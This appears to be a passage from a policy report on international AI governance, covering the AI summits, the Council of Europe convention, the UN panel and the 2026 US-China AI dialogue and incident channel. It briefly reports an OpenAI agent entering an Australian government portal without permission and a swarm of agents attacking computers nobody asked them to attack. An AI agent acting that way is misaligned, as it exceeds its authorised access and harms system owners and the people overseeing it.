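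At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made the most specific promises. Sixteen developers promised to publish safety plans, to define what level of risk from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. One of them was Zhipu, or Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 two years later. Each company sets its own limits and judges its own compliance, so Zhipu could release a model that Anthropic's researchers considered dangerous without admitting that it had broken its promise.

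Twenty-seven countries and the EU also signed a ministerial statement in Seoul. China attended but did not sign.

The United States and China reversed their earlier positions at the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The United States wanted less regulation, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain's official reason was that the text was too vague about global governance and national security.

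The declaration from India's summit in Delhi in February 2026 had more than 80 signatories, including the United States and China. It dealt mainly with spreading AI's benefits and was again voluntary. American support returned as the summits moved away from catastrophic risk, their original subject.

### A convention, a panel and a proposed organisation

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has produced the only treaty devoted to AI. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. Countries that ratify it must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and report on what they have done. It takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by Council members, and had not reached that number by the end of 2025.

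Even in force, the convention would do little about dangerous models. It exempts national defence, lets governments exclude activities that protect national security, and mostly leaves out research and development on systems not yet in use. China is not a party, and a government that ratified the convention could still let its companies train any model they liked, provided people's rights were respected when the model was used.

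The United Nations has concentrated on evidence and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who will write a yearly report on AI's opportunities and risks. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with its first meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with civilian AI. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American official, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council the previous autumn that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. The panel's role of writing reports falls far short of such control.

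China has proposed an organisation of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at a meeting of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies. Donald Trump had already left the meeting, which helped China present itself as the steadier partner, according to Dunya News' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The Chinese government offered the organisation mainly as a way to share technology and agree on common rules, particularly with poorer countries, and did not propose limits on frontier training.

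### Washington and Beijing before 2026

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would hold direct talks on AI, but officials did not meet until May 2024, in Geneva. In Lima that November, the presidents affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty, and neither side offered the other a way to check compliance.

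The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years, according to the newsletter post *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Academics and former officials kept meeting in the meantime. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025), from a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a round in Dubai in November 2025 with more than 30 participants. They worked through specific scenarios and discussed how to sort AI risks into levels. They were also still trying to settle what each side means by "loss of control". Officials will need shared terms if they have to explain an emergency to each other at short notice.

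### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A few days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. The White House took longer to confirm the agreement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that at first only informal remarks by Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported the Chinese announcement.

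Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. He expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about 18 weeks to start. On 20 September, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York for trade talks and also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

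It matters which officials attend the talks. Trade officials already meet regularly, and they can offer something in return for a concession, such as lower tariffs. But they know little about testing models, and an unrelated trade dispute, such as one over soybeans, could delay a discussion of cyberattacks.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published nearly identical accounts of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council used the same phrases with "AI" in place of "SI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council "in November 2026".

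The names differ partly because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he thinks makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House stated that both presidents had agreed to use the new term, according to Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept the old one. This could complicate diplomacy, because researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, while the Trump administration uses it for AI in general, including ordinary chatbots. Negotiators of a future agreement to limit "SI" would first have to settle which of these it covers.

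The incident channel is the most practical result so far. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. If an American company's agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might take it for an American attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But in their announcements the two governments did not define an incident, name the people who would answer, or say whether companies had to report incidents to their own governments first. The channel also works only if officials answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

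The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their militaries in a crisis, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Analysts quoted in the article saw no major breakthrough, but some thought the working groups could help stable relations outlast the two leaders' friendship.

### Shenzhen in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the two sides to use the dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release and to avoid misunderstandings, as reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not commit to slowing AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

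Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, on 19 November.

Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but he described the promise in two different ways. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. If a general approved an attack and 500 drones then chose their own targets, the general's approval would satisfy the second version but perhaps not the first.

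Even the narrower version goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But being "involved" could mean anything from studying each target for an hour to approving a list of 200 targets in a minute. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the promise will work.

The presidents also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without defining it. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries.

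It is unclear whether officials held the AI dialogue promised for November separately from the presidents' meeting. Bessent said in September that senior officials would discuss AI risks in Shenzhen, according to *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) on 凤凰网, a Hong Kong broadcaster's site. The news agency IANS, however, took the promised exchange to be the presidents' own meeting. If officials did meet separately, their session has had no visible result beyond the presidents' promises. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

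### Pause, pace or race

The September talks followed weeks of public argument over whether to slow AI down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive then published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training.

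Two things had changed Amodei's mind. AI was doing a growing share of the work of building new AI, so progress had sped up sharply since the summer. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

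His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check its training as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access and has since begun working with them.

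Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers now have models worth studying. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could barely act in the world or deceive people. That year, the Future of Life Institute called on developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports building it.

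In a November essay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He also asked Congress for speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without human control. In early December he reportedly said that he would back a verifiable global pause if China joined. He seems to have changed his mind, because China's participation would address his worry about authoritarian states but not the one about lost benefits.

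The US and Chinese governments both first treated slowing down as a trick by the other side. Trump called the fear of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China win. China's leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States. These accusations cannot both be right, and the simplest explanation is that each government assumed anything that slowed its own companies would help its rival.

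Amodei gave Beijing some grounds for suspicion. He promised that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and he wants export controls to stay. To a Chinese official, this could easily look like a request that China stay behind. Anthropic would benefit too, since leading companies lose least when everybody slows down. Amodei is therefore a poor person to argue for the plan in China, though this doesn't make the plan wrong.

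The tone later softened. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advises against counting them out, but its headline seems a fair summary of what the two men had done by December.

Several Chinese scholars want something in between. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggests narrower work, such as joint exercises for AI emergencies and exchanges on testing. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would extend the promise on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia and add detailed procedures. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants any exchange to go both ways, and says China would not accept rules the United States wrote alone. They don't speak for the government, but their proposals are close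 to what the two presidents later agreed.

### What keeps getting in the way

The fear of falling behind comes up at almost every stage. In early September, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Eleven days later he was discussing AI risks with He Lifeng. He may have been sincere both times, but a negotiator who thinks losing the lead is the worst outcome can offer very little that would slow his own side. After Shenzhen, Bessent described American technological leadership as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

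Export controls make this worse, because they show China that the United States is trying to hold it back. The obvious trade would be for Washington to offer better chips in return for inspections of the data centres that receive them, which would give Beijing something it wants. Instead, the administration tightened the controls in the week of the summit. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200s they were allowed to buy, as China tries to build its own chip industry. If that continues, Beijing will have less reason each year to accept such an offer.

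Military secrecy has shaped nearly every text. The Council of Europe's treaty exempts defence, and the UN panel may study only civilian AI. At a conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries signed a list of principles, but the United States and China did not.

The promise made in Shenzhen covers the armed forces, but checking it would be harder than counting missiles, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show whether an officer or a program chose the target. An inspector would need records from the command system, which either army would be very unlikely to show a rival. Each side might still keep the promise, since few generals want a machine to start a war without their approval.

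American competition law can make even well-meant cooperation between AI companies illegal, because it generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promised one another to delay stronger models, their customers could argue that they had formed a cartel, and a court might not accept safety as a defence. Amodei admits that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could grant an exemption or impose the limits itself, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. One advantage of beginning with evaluators is that each company can let them in without asking its competitors.

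The two leaders also seem to disagree about the danger. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has insisted that it develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). But Chinese officials rejected Amodei's proposal as quickly as Trump did, and "human control" commits a government to very little, so Xi's position doesn't mean Beijing is ready to slow down. Still, how much checking an agreement needs depends on the less worried side, which in 2026 appears to be Washington.

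### Why nobody is negotiating a treaty

Trump and Xi reached their understandings over a few days of meetings. A treaty would take much longer, partly because American law requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve it. That means 67 votes if every senator takes part, and no party has held that many seats since the 1960s. A president can make a political promise alone, but the next president can drop it just as easily.

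Each extra country adds another chance of refusal. The treaty that bans all nuclear test explosions has been open for signature since 1996, but it takes effect only when 44 listed states have ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where diplomats negotiated the treaty, works by consensus and has not completed another treaty since.

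Delay is particularly harmful in AI, because the definitions in a treaty go out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention took four and a quarter years to move from opening for signature to taking effect, not counting the long negotiations beforehand. Suppose an AI treaty opened today with a limit of 1e26 FLOP and took as long. If methods improved threefold or sixfold a year, the ability that needs 1e26 FLOP today would by then need only

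$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^{4.25}} \approx 9.4 \times 10^{23} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{10^{26}}{6^{4.25}} \approx 4.9 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The first is about twice what Covenant-72B used, and the second is less than INTELLECT-1 used. The limit would be obsolete by the time it became law. Negotiators could avoid this by putting the number in an annex that a small committee can change, but then governments would have to trust the committee.

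Treaties between two countries can be much quicker. New START took effect ten months after the American and Russian presidents signed it, even though it needed the Senate's approval. But the treaty continued an inspection system the two countries had developed over two decades, and the United States and China have nothing similar for AI.

An informal promise can also last. The ban on nuclear tests never took effect, yet for more than 25 years after 1996 the United States, Russia and China refrained from full test explosions. It helped that seismometers worldwide can detect an underground blast, so a violation would have been noticed. A promise not to hack is harder to check, because hackers are much harder to trace than explosions. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. The thefts seemed to fall for a while,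 but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

A secret training run is more like the hacking than the explosion, so an informal promise to limit training would probably be fragile without some of the checks engineers have proposed. A promise to share warnings would be less fragile, because neither side gains much by breaking it.

| Agreement | United States | China | Legal force | Who checks it |
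|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | None | Nobody |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Most leading companies | Zhipu and a few others | None | Each company |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed | Not a party | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | Members review each other's reports |
| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | None | Nobody |
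| Paris statement, 2025 | Refused | Signed | None | Nobody |
| UN panel's membership, 2026 | Voted against | Not opposed | The panel only advises | Not applicable |
| Delhi declaration, 2026 | Signed | Signed | None | Nobody |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | None | Nobody |
| Promise on military decisions, November 2026 | Agreed | Agreed, by Bessent's account | None | Nobody |

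### Private builders

None of these agreements would stop a non-state group from training a model. The ministers in Seoul listed, among the risks they considered severe, a model that could give non-state actors meaningful help in making chemical or biological weapons. But they were worried about groups that use such a model rather than train one, and they planned to address the risk through the companies that build it.

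Bessent's aim in May, to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, was more direct. The two governments could naturally start there, because neither wants a criminal gang or an armed movement to have such models and neither would have to give up its own. Xiao also counts attacks by non-state groups among the risks that cross borders. But the sentences on AI that the governments published in September did not mention such groups. The governments promised only to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up the incident channel.

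One likely reason is that the most effective measure would hurt China more than the United States. The best free models come from Chinese companies, so an agreement against proliferation would mean asking Beijing to restrict one of its most successful exports. The leading American companies already keep their best weights private. Cai warns against using AI security as an excuse to treat open-source models as a threat.

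The United States has also endorsed open models when that served its interests. In July 2026 all 21 APEC members, including the United States and China, adopted the *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), which encourages governments to support open-source models that have strong safeguards. A government could cite this wording to defend nearly any release, because nobody has agreed how strong the safeguards must be or how long they must last once the weights are public.

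The incident channel could help after an attack. If a volunteer network in Texas lost control of an agent and it attacked a Chinese bank, Washington could tell Beijing that no American agency was responsible and ask for the data needed to find the culprits. But Beijing would have to believe the denial, and a state hiding its own attack would say the same thing.

The promise that currently affects private groups most is probably the one Zhipu and the other companies made in Seoul to withhold any model whose risks they cannot control. If the companies kept it strictly, groups that depend on free weights would have fewer new models to use. But the companies decide for themselves what the promise requires, and they compete for the same users.
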